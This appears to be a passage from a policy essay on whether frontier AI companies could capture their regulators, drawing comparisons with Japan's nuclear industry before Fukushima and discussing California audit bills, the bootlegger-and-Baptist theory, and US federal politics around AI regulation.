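California may be the first place where this matters. Nine days after signing the two audit bills, Newsom ordered a state agency to consult national experts and advise him by 16 November on placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies. The agency also had to consider independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

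Compulsory access would prevent a company from shutting out its evaluators after an embarrassing report, but it would still matter who chose them. If the state assigned the auditors and charged the companies for them, the auditors would lose most of their reason to please the companies, though the problem of shared assumptions would remain.

### Strict rules as a barrier to competitors

Many critics of AI regulation fear that the largest companies will welcome strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this classic theory of capture to technology. Large companies gain a great deal from a rule that hampers competitors, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to notice, so the companies lobby harder. Dickinson would rather leave most harms to general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which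 no single industry wrote. He also cites Metcalf's 2025 paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* for the view that AI is especially prone to capture.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about alcohol laws. The Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported the same bans because they sold it illegally. On this theory, people who sincerely fear AI provide cover for companies that want to get rid of competitors.

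The companies' behaviour mostly doesn't fit the theory, though the theory is coherent. Bootleggers would have supported SB 1047, but large parts of the industry fought it. Ball, who is sceptical of a central regulator, says technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Using AI policy against competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One expert thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, since the expense already excludes small firms. Another said AI companies had yet to make their products profitable, but that objection is weaker now that Anthropic has listed on the stock market.

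Some rules could still have this effect without anyone planning it. A yearly audit would burden a small developer much more than it would burden Google, unless the law exempts small developers, as SB 1047 did by covering only the largest models. California's register might also favour large auditors over small ones. Licensed accounting firms automatically satisfy some of its independence and reporting requirements, while a nonprofit that knows more about AI has to prove it meets them.

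Accusations of capture can themselves be a lobbying tool. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that name for cases in which an industry warns of capture to prevent regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some of the companies and investors making the charge are sincere. One way to test the charge is to look at what the accuser proposes instead. Someone worried that a rule favours large companies could ask for an exemption for small ones, so an accuser who wants no rule at all probably has another objection.

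### Where the comparison with Japan holds

The most obvious difference is that AI leaders warn the public about their own products. In Japan, the safety myth made any new rule look like an admission that nuclear plants were unsafe. An AI company that has already said its technology could be catastrophic has much less to fear from a rule based on that risk.

But warnings have not made the companies accept binding rules. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. An executive who warns of a danger may also gain influence, since he appears to be one of the few people who understand it. Officials may then turn to him for answers, whereas the safety myth discouraged Japanese officials from asking questions.

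Rivalry between AI companies is a better safeguard. Japan's utilities had no such rivalry, but AI companies have disagreed in public over particular bills. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded that the amended version would probably do more good than harm. Legislators could therefore hear from one developer that a rule was workable when another said it was not.

But one interviewed expert considered "industry consensus" the biggest channel of influence, because governments tend to defer to it. Trade associations can create the impression of consensus, and two interviewees said that in Europe the largest companies may have the most control over these associations. The September 2026 accord shows that fierce competitors can agree on self-regulation. If these companies regularly agreed on a common position before meeting officials, they would begin to resemble FEPC.

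Relations between AI developers and the US government are also more openly hostile than those between Japan's nuclear industry and its government were. The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation in March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute was partly about how the military may use AI. METI fought TEPCO over the electricity market, but they seem unlikely to have gone to court over how reactors should be used.

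The US government has its own reasons for wanting light regulation, as METI had for wanting reactors. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but gave up after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025). In spring 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. Yet the White House was also discussing a working group of executives and officials to consider how the government might review new models. An administration that believes regulation would help China doesn't need lobbyists to persuade it to oppose regulation. Its policy may be as bad for safety as one that results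 from capture, but calling it capture would require evidence that the companies changed the administration's mind.

Capture is harder to detect in frontier AI than it was in Japan's nuclear industry because AI has no settled standard. Japan's nuclear regulators had written guidelines and licensed every plant, so an investigator could compare successive versions of a rule. Frontier AI has no licensing regime to weaken. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared weak regulation or none, and if the industry causes this by preventing rules, there may be no earlier, stricter rule to compare with the result.

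The closest Japanese precedent is how Japan handled the risk of severe nuclear accidents. Voluntary safety measures were a defensible first step in 1992, when the subject was new, but they were still voluntary when the tsunami struck in 2011.
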